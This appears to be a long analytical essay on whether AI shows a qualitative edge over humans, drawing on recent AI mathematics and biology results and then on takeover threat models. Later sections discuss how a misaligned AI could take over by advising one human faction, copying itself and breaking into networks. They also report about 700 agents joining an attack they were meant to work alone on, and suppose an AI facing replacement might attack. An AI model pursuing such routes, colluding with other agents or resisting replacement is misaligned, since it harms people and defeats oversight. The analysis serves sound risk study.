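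Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best evidence that AI can replace experiments. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them.

However, AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from around 170,000 examples that scientists had determined over about five decades, rather than working them out from the laws of physics. It also compared related proteins from different species. Those comparisons contain the results of a much longer series of trials, since evolution tends to preserve changes that leave a protein working. AlphaFold used patterns in these data much better than people had, so its success came partly from better inference. Yudkowsky can fairly count this against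 people who said the problem was hopeless. But the field had exceptionally good data, and there is no comparable archive of nanomachines.

Knowing a protein's shape also isn't enough to predict everything it will do. Designing a whole organism is harder still, because many parts have to work together. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI models trained on natural genomes, much as chatbots are trained on text, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They modelled the genomes on a small, well-studied phage. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working phages.

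That is a success rate of only about 5 per cent, but blind trial and error would never have found a genome that worked. The phage they started from has a genome of about 5,400 letters, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length, almost all of them useless. The models must have learned a great deal about what makes a genome work, although following the general plan of a known phage made the task much easier.

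On the other hand, a single design would probably have failed. If each design had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, King and colleagues would have needed to test nearly 60 to be 95 per cent sure of at least one success. The experiment therefore supports the critic's claim that new designs need testing, but it weakens the idea that testing means building one slow prototype after another, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. Better inference narrowed an impossibly large search to a few hundred candidates, and trials identified the ones that worked. It is uncertain whether a human team could have matched the models, but given decades it could probably have altered the same phage piece by piece.

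Trials mattered even more in an experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026. The companies used GPT-5 to look for cheaper ways to make proteins with machinery taken out of cells, a common laboratory method. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots in Ginkgo's laboratory tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the best reduced the cost of producing one standard test protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous record.

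GPT-5 had to choose sensible mixtures and learn from the results, so reasoning contributed something. But ordinary optimisation software might also have made large gains with 36,000 tests, and the 40 per cent figure alone doesn't show how much better GPT-5 did than such software would have. Nothing about the result suggests that GPT-5 is qualitatively smarter than people, since a large enough team of biochemists could have tested the same mixtures, though a single biochemist testing one a day would have needed almost a century.

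The robots could run an average of about 6,000 tests per round because each test uses a tiny amount of cheap liquid. A developer who had to build a new reactor for each test could afford far fewer tests, and would gain much more from an AI that got the design right in a few attempts.

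## What AI systems have discovered so far

GPT-5's cheaper recipe for a protein took 36,000 laboratory tests. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has made its most striking discoveries there. By late November 2026, AI systems had produced proofs that appear to settle two of the subject's most famous problems. Four questions help to tell whether a discovery shows a qualitative gap or only a quantitative one:

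1. Did humans have the same information?
2. How many attempts did the discovery take, and how much money?
3. Who checked the result?
4. Could a human team have reached it with more time?

Announcements often don't answer the first two questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results on long-standing open problems, which the company said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But Scientific American reported that, according to experts who read the paper, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many. That number matters because ten successes would be much more impressive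 in twenty attempts than in two thousand.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI designed a test that makes the attempts and costs public. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some deep and some that few people ever tried to solve. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked the 68 he thought most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

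The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean check is very reliable, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026):

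| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The successful ones accounted for less than $5,500 of that, so more than 97 per cent of the money went on failures. Someone who already knew which problems Astra could solve would have paid a few hundred dollars for each, compared with about $44,000 for someone who didn't.

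A human team could plausibly have solved the same five problems. People had at least as much information as the models, which worked offline with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced them, and mathematicians write such papers every year. This doesn't prove that people would have solved these five, but nothing about the results requires AI that is qualitatively smarter than people.

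By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month, which contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Until mathematicians have read those others, the Lean proofs deserve much more confidence.

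Epoch AI made 172 attempts on problems outside Astra's five and solved none, and a more capable model then solved many problems at once. This is some evidence that repeated attempts by a weaker model can't always replace a stronger one. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI tried most of the unsolved problems only two to five times each, and OpenAI may have spent far more on each problem.

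### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The same unreleased model had already produced a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, in units where its density is 1, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν (nu) is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

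On 8 September, OpenAI announced a blowup with a smooth outside force, which the prize rules allow. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on the Euler equations, the simpler case with no viscosity. In November they claimed the harder version of Navier–Stokes as well:

| | No viscosity (Euler) | Viscosity (Navier–Stokes) |
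|---|---|---|
| With an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
| Without an outside force | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge, not yet fully checkable |

OpenAI's agents built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who had worked out how to build a blowup from an infinite sequence of layers, each of them a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force they needed was not smooth, and the prize requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work, and that making the force smooth was the remaining step.

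A false rumour also helped OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on 1 September after hearing that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Believing that a problem is within reach helps a company decide where to spend millions of dollars.

About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started on the whole set of problems. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their total would be 880,000 hours, about a year's work for 440 full-time employees. They produced around 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, which is very roughly a million books' worth of text. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported figure of $15 million.

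OpenAI's staff also steered the agents. They told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a blowup. When a group of nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas between groups. A good research director makes decisions like these, and it is hard to know how well the agents would have done without that guidance.

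Lean has confirmed the proof, but human review was slower. The day after the announcement, the physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried" (Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*).

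The dispute is mostly about where the ideas came from. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. Only OpenAI can currently check this, so the first of the four questions doesn't have a fully satisfactory answer.

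The fourth is easier. Martínez-Zoroa said "it would have been nice to do this ourselves", which suggests he didn't think the idea was beyond human reach. He and Córdoba had done much of the work, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close using weaker AI tools. A few good mathematicians could probably have finished the proof within some years. The AI's advantage here seems quantitative, though very large.

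The November result, a blowup with no outside force, would be stronger if correct. But when Buckmaster and Alpöge announced it, they hadn't released the numerical data that their 79-page paper relies on, so nobody outside the team could fully check the result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

More surprisingly, Alpöge said on the same day, 20 November, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many people regard it as the most important open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood family, has a real part of one-half. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size strays from the standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, that number strays as little as possible.

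Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard version of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. It would be very surprising if all these checks were wrong.

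The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood the proof yet. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright.

This proof is the best candidate so far for a qualitative gap. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that a proof would surely need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof also seems to work for reasons that experts are struggling to follow. People who expected AI to become qualitatively smarter than us should have predicted results like this, so their view deserves some credit.

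One reason to hesitate is that Alpöge did much of the thinking. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints much of his note, in which he describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the right version of the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Its most startling suggestion was a replacement for multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point. An older proof of a related result depends on multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude instead used a chain of constructions called theta lifts, with about √X links for a sum of length X, or about a million links when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish mathematicians, but he also asked what else the chain's length could have been. The idea seemed natural to him once he had seen it, though that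 doesn't show a person would have thought of it.

The size of the proof is also misleading. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. The written work behind the original runs to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, one person would need 68 years to write that much, but a team of seventy could do it in about a year.

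The strongest challenge to a qualitative gap between AI and people may come from Alessandro Masullo, who has spent almost twelve years on his own proof without using AI. Friends released his 940-page draft hours after Alpöge's announcement. In a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called the draft credible and free of major gaps. But Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that readers using AI models soon found problems, and that Masullo had not yet stated or proved his main theorems about the zeros. The draft is weak evidence about what people can do unless he or someone else can repair it, in which case one person could have solved the problem in little more than a decade.

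The long history of failed attempts to prove the hypothesis is also weaker evidence of a qualitative gap than it seems. The test for such a gap allows something closer to thousands of mathematicians working together for a century, and nobody has ever organised that. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. So the proof came out of about six weeks in which AI systems and people built quickly on each other's discoveries, much as Grace says human societies do over generations.

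### Results that no program can check

Lean gives a definite answer about whether a proof is correct, but most sciences have no equivalent. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). The New York Times reported a Copenhagen group's statement that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

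If the group is right, people who had already made much progress toward the discovery gave Claude information that most biologists lacked. Claude may still have contributed something important, since a fresh reader can notice what a team has missed for years. Finding out would require a record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added. But on the group's account, the discovery is poor evidence of even a large quantitative gap between Claude and people, because people did the slow part of the work.

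*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gives a clearer negative result. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

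Human teams could have done this work, since two already had. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, researchers who have written a paper on a question are unusually well placed to judge whether somebody else has answered it, and their verdict should count for more than a high score on a test with known answers. Being able to run every experiment evidently wasn't enough to produce research they would accept.

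### Why success in mathematics may not carry over to weapons

An AI that works on mathematics can try and discard thousands of bad ideas using only some computing. Astra's failed attempts on the Erdős problems used up no rare materials, broke no equipment and alerted nobody. A weapons developer with the same failure rate would have to build and test prototypes, most of which would fail. An engineer with a promising design also still has to find someone to make it, while a Lean proof is finished once it passes the check.

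Mathematics also differs from developing new technology in the information it requires. Everything mathematicians need for a proof follows from axioms they already accept, so enough thinking could in principle find it. The Manhattan Project needed experiments to learn how plutonium from a reactor behaved, because it could not have worked that out from axioms.

Even famous theorems can have little direct effect on technology. Quanta Magazine notes that the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and don't reach infinite speed. Engineers will keep designing aircraft with the same equations. For decades, mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true and had published hundreds of papers and books on its consequences, so anyone who wanted to use them could already have tried.

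One of OpenAI's August results bears on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for keeping messages secret. An AI that found a fast way to break a widely used encryption method could do great damage without having to manufacture anything. Better mathematics might also improve simulations of molecules.

Yudkowsky is more alarmed. He had long treated the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign, and he compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that could enrich it further. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously but suggests that AI could instead solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

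Yudkowsky's phrase applies to a lot of software and perhaps much of AI research, because a computer can run the tests. It applies less well to weapons, because an AI couldn't run millions of test explosions, even though each would have a definite result. So the mathematical results are quite strong evidence that AI could speed up its own improvement, but much weaker evidence that it could soon produce a new weapon by the same methods.

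AI's current limits should not be very reassuring, because people have been bad at predicting where it will stall. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### What would count as a clear qualitative gap

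In technology, the clearest sign that an AI was qualitatively smarter than people would be a device that worked on one of the first attempts in a field where large, well-funded teams had failed for decades. The AI would need to have designed it from data those teams also had, without a person choosing the approach. Experts would also have to be unable to explain why the device worked, even after studying it for years with the full record of the AI's reasoning. A device that met only some of these conditions could be the result of luck, secret data or a very large number of trials.

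Researchers could also test directly whether more workers and more time make up for lower ability. They could give thousands of copies of a model about as good as a human expert the equivalent of several centuries to work on a problem. If the copies failed, and one copy of a stronger model then solved it in a week with the same information, that would be good evidence that the stronger model had an ability that extra workers and time couldn't replace. The experiment would be impractical with people, and the copies would be an imperfect substitute for a human team because they might all share a blind spot that people don't have.

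The Riemann proof may become better evidence as people study it. If mathematicians still can't follow its central idea in ten years, a qualitative gap will look much more likely, at least in mathematics. If they are teaching the proof to graduate students by then, it will still be unclear whether they could have found it themselves. A repaired version of Masullo's draft would be far better evidence that they could have.

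## How large a technological lead must be, and whether defenders keep up

If AI gives someone a powerful technology before anyone else has it, how much harm the owner can do depends on how far behind everyone else is, how long they stay behind, and whether they can protect themselves in the meantime.

Richard Ngo has said that one modern human could not take over the stone-age world. They might know about steel, guns and antibiotics but would have no mines, furnaces or trained workers, and a few hunters with spears could stop them. An enormous lead in knowledge can therefore be of very little use. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo draws almost the opposite lesson from three early sixteenth-century conquerors, who he thinks won with much smaller leads.

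### Conquest with a modest lead

| Conqueror | His own force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521, two years after landing |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, which was larger still | Seized the emperor soon after arriving in 1532, but Spain gained full control only in 1572 |
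| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Wealthy states around the Indian Ocean | Held the strategic ports he wanted by 1513 |

Horses, steel armour and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's tactic of taking the emperor hostage.

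Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Bostrom's definition of a superpower sets a similar standard for each ability. This standard looks too high for a takeover, because Cortés took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, after landing with about a thousandth as many troops as the city could field.

However, Cortés won with far more than 500 men. By the final siege he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The conflict was closer to a civil war that left the newcomers in charge. The East India Company gained control of Bengal after 1757 partly by persuading a commander in the ruler's army to change sides. Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial and thinks AI could win in the same way, by advising one human faction against the others until the AI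 was in charge. That seems plausible, but it means the lead an attacker needs depends partly on how divided its opponents are.

Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan before the city fell, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook, gives the epidemic as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. In Peru, smallpox had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. One critic adds that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had a drug against malaria.

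Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that it reached Mexico only after he had taken the emperor hostage. He adds that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still, on paper, have been hundreds or thousands of times stronger than the invaders. The critic answers that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses much more than 90 per cent of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders or bring in the harvest. This is probably true of Peru, where the dead included most of the court.

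Disease played no part in Afonso's success, so his case best escapes the objection. But he took ports rather than empires, had more support from home, and had better ships than his opponents. The size of the Spanish lead is also disputed. One military historian puts the weapons of the Americas thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. If that is right, Mexico and Peru are poor examples of conquest with a modest lead.

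The three cases still show that a small force can sometimes defeat a much larger one without being qualitatively smarter, since nobody thinks the Spanish had that advantage over the Aztecs. They don't show how often this happens. A reader asked Kokotajlo why small groups don't take over countries more often today, and suggested that a leading power might punish anyone who tried. The Aztecs had no such protector, but an AI that attacked one country might have to deal with several others.

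The conquerors succeeded where Ngo's time traveller would fail because they had the means to use their technological lead. They brought working weapons and comrades, and they found empires with a central authority they could take over and subjects willing to rebel. A misaligned AI would bring no weapons, but it could copy itself and pay to use, or break into, the modern world's many banks, networks and factories. The stone-age comparison therefore makes a takeover look harder than it would be for an AI, at least for one with access to the internet.

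### How speed stretches a lead

A lead of a few months could be worth years if AI makes technology advance faster. Suppose two developers are four months apart, and each starts to invent ten times faster on reaching a certain level of AI. The leader gets there first and makes 40 months' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the follower arrives. After that both move at the faster pace. The follower is still only four months behind on the calendar but is more than three years behind in technology. In general:

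effective lead = lead on the calendar × speed-up

If experiments that nobody could speed up took up a fifth of the work, the overall speed-up couldn't exceed five, and a four-month lead would be worth at most 20 months.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. But such comparisons rely on test scores, and a model that matches another on tests may do worse on long research projects. They also cover only models that outsiders can test, while companies keep stronger ones to themselves for a time, as OpenAI did with the model behind its mathematical results. Nor does the estimate measure the gap between two leading companies, or between the United States and China. Someone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, so a small group could have nearly the best AI but only a tiny fraction of a large company's research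 labour.

Some people expect a small lead in AI to become permanent. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that once AI does most AI research, the leader's better AI will also improve faster, so the gap can only grow. They think whoever was slightly ahead at that point could use the advantage to build weapons that disarm everyone else.

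Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the leader's research labour rises a hundredfold and the follower's does the same four months later. On the values MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole, the leader would be ahead by about nine years of progress at the old pace when the follower got its increase. That lead would shrink to about six years by the end of the leader's first year and to about one year after a decade, because the leader would reach the harder problems first. On these numbers, the leader's advantage would be brief. The calculation assumes that research labour stays constant after the jump, and the lead would last longer if it kept growing. AI research itself may not follow the same pattern as the wider economy.

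The leader also has only four calendar months to build anything. If a new weapon required plants on the scale of the Manhattan Project's, the follower would have the design long before the leader had finished building them. A short lead is much more useful for a weapon that is software, or that the leader can make from common materials with existing equipment.

Even with finished weapons, a large lead in one very destructive technology doesn't automatically make its owner the ruler of everyone else. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years, a little longer than the 40 months in the example, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. But the United States had few bombs at first and didn't try to conquer the world with them, so the case can't show what a more ruthless owner could have done.

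### Whether defenders would keep up

Anyone who attacked with a new technology would face defenders who also had AI. The research that produced a new disease or a new kind of cyberattack could also produce vaccines, detectors and more secure software. If many companies and governments had similar systems, a single hostile system would have only a small share of the world's research labour. Defenders would also benefit from everything invented by then, especially if less capable systems come first, as Christiano expects.

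One critic of Yudkowsky suggests that by the time an AI can build machines that outdo living cells, people may be able to copy their minds into computers, where no biological virus could infect them. This would do little to protect them from hackers. But the general point that defenses also improve doesn't depend on such an exotic example. A story in which an AI from the 2030s attacks today's hospitals, laboratories and computer networks leaves out years of preparation.

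This argument assumes that AI improves gradually enough for defenders to prepare. Critics point out that nobody has a theory of how much capability a given investment will produce. A developer who spent ten times as much on a new method might suddenly get a system far better at science and deception than any other. Someone who doesn't know when such a jump will come may still draw a smooth curve as a best guess, because averaging over many possible dates smooths the jump out. A smooth forecast of this kind is therefore no evidence that the jump won't happen.

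Karnofsky argues instead that a balance of power between AI systems protects people only if enough of the systems stay on people's side. If AIs find it easier to cooperate with each other than with us, adding more of them to defend us makes the attack larger. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack although the company had meant each to work alone, which is slight evidence for this concern. But they were all working in one company's test, and none was assigned to stop the others. Systems from rival developers, with different training, might be less likely to cooperate. For a balance of power to work, people would need good evidence that the defending AIs were trustworthy, however many there were.

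Some attacks may also cost much less than any defence against them, because an attacker can choose one weak point while defenders have to protect all of them. If a missile shield stopped 99 of 100 warheads, the remaining one would still destroy a city. Defence against disease is harder still because it has to reach so many people. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days. Regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December, and billions of people waited longer for a dose of any vaccine.

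Defenders do better where they can act before the attack, or where protection is easy to copy. A software company can send the same fix to a billion devices for almost nothing, although hospitals and power companies may take months to install it. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation without knowing which disease is coming. A four-month delay before others get a dangerous capability could also help defenders a lot. By the conversion above, if the leading developers spent those months on protection, they might make more than three years' worth of progress on it.

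The lead an attacker needs varies a great deal from one technology to another. Even a lead of several years might not be enough if the technology is easy to defend against. If attack is far easier than defence, an attacker may not need a lead at all, because people who have the same technology still can't protect themselves with it.

### How rivals react to a coming lead

States may not wait to find out how large a rival's lead will become. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes two levels of military advantage that AI could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents in most conflicts but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. It might come from much better drones, or from a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic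 monopoly" would remove the nuclear deterrents too, for example by revealing the location of every submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down all the missiles.

A strategic monopoly is very hard to achieve. A state with 1,000 warheads that lost 99 per cent of them in a surprise attack would still have ten, enough to destroy several of the attacker's largest cities. The attacker would also have to be almost certain of success before trying, even though it could never fully test its system.

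Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish in Mexico, and suggest its rivals might be as overwhelmed as the Aztecs were. Kokotajlo uses the same history to argue that a conqueror's advantage doesn't have to be overwhelming. On either reading, rivals have good reason to worry about a lead well before anyone has used it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. A state could secretly interfere with the rival's training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They argue that this threat would deter any state from trying. They call the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that an attack would bring devastating retaliation. They think the leading AI powers are already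 in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see more of what happens inside them.

The threat of sabotage is credible in one respect, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an act everyone can recognise, the launch of a weapon. Sabotage would have to come before the dangerous system worked, and a training run about to give a state a decisive lead may look much like any other. If AI can turn a four-month lead into one of several years, a rival that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion risks attacking a harmless project. Sabotage is also less useful against a state that has already copied its best model to many places.

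Such a stand-off could cause a catastrophe without anyone inventing a new weapon. A state that merely feared a coming monopoly might bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, and the rival might retaliate. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while it still had no atomic bomb. The danger would have come from a lead that was about to disappear. An AI leader that expected to lose its advantage within months could also be tempted to threaten war while it was still ahead.

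### Ruling, destroying and killing everyone

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They looked at three methods:

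- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter, because humans are so numerous and so widely spread.
- **Disease.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team thought that engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
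- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Far more potent industrial gases could, in amounts smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic, but an AI would have to produce them without anyone stopping it.

The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human workers. Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. The report is less reassuring. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war, could not rule out extinction through disease, and called heating the planet a "true extinction threat", though they were unsure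 how much AI would add to it. They also noted that an attacker could combine several methods.

The warheads and the gases already exist, so the study can't show that an AI would fail with an invention nobody has thought of. But most of the requirements it lists would also apply to a new weapon. Whatever an AI invented, it would still have to get the thing built, avoid discovery, and survive the loss of the people who run the power stations.

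The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND's study asks the wrong question, since those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. Its example is the Netherlands in May 1940, where nine million people surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. This understates what the surrender required, because the German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb more cities. But the general point is sound, because an attacker that can frighten or deceive people into obeying does not need to hunt down survivors.

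The attacker's task depends heavily on the result it wants:

| Outcome | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|
| Kill tens of millions | Carry out one successful attack |
| Rule the world | Remove every rival's power to retaliate, then hold off new challengers |
| Kill everyone | Reach every isolated group of survivors and keep its own machines running without people |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human control. They argue that evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world would all fail to adapt. A permanent loss of control could come without any disaster, if people handed over more and more decisions until they had no realistic way to take them back.

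Killing tens of millions requires by far the smallest lead, though the attacker may not survive the retaliation. A terrorist group, a desperate government or an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might accept that risk. An attacker that wants to rule must keep its lead until it can prevent anyone else from catching up.

Killing everyone in a single campaign looks even harder for an AI that wants to survive, because it would lose the people who maintain its computers before it could replace them. But as the Existential Risk Observatory points out, an AI that had taken control could wait and have people build the robots that would replace them. Its initial technological lead would then only have to be large enough for it to rule.
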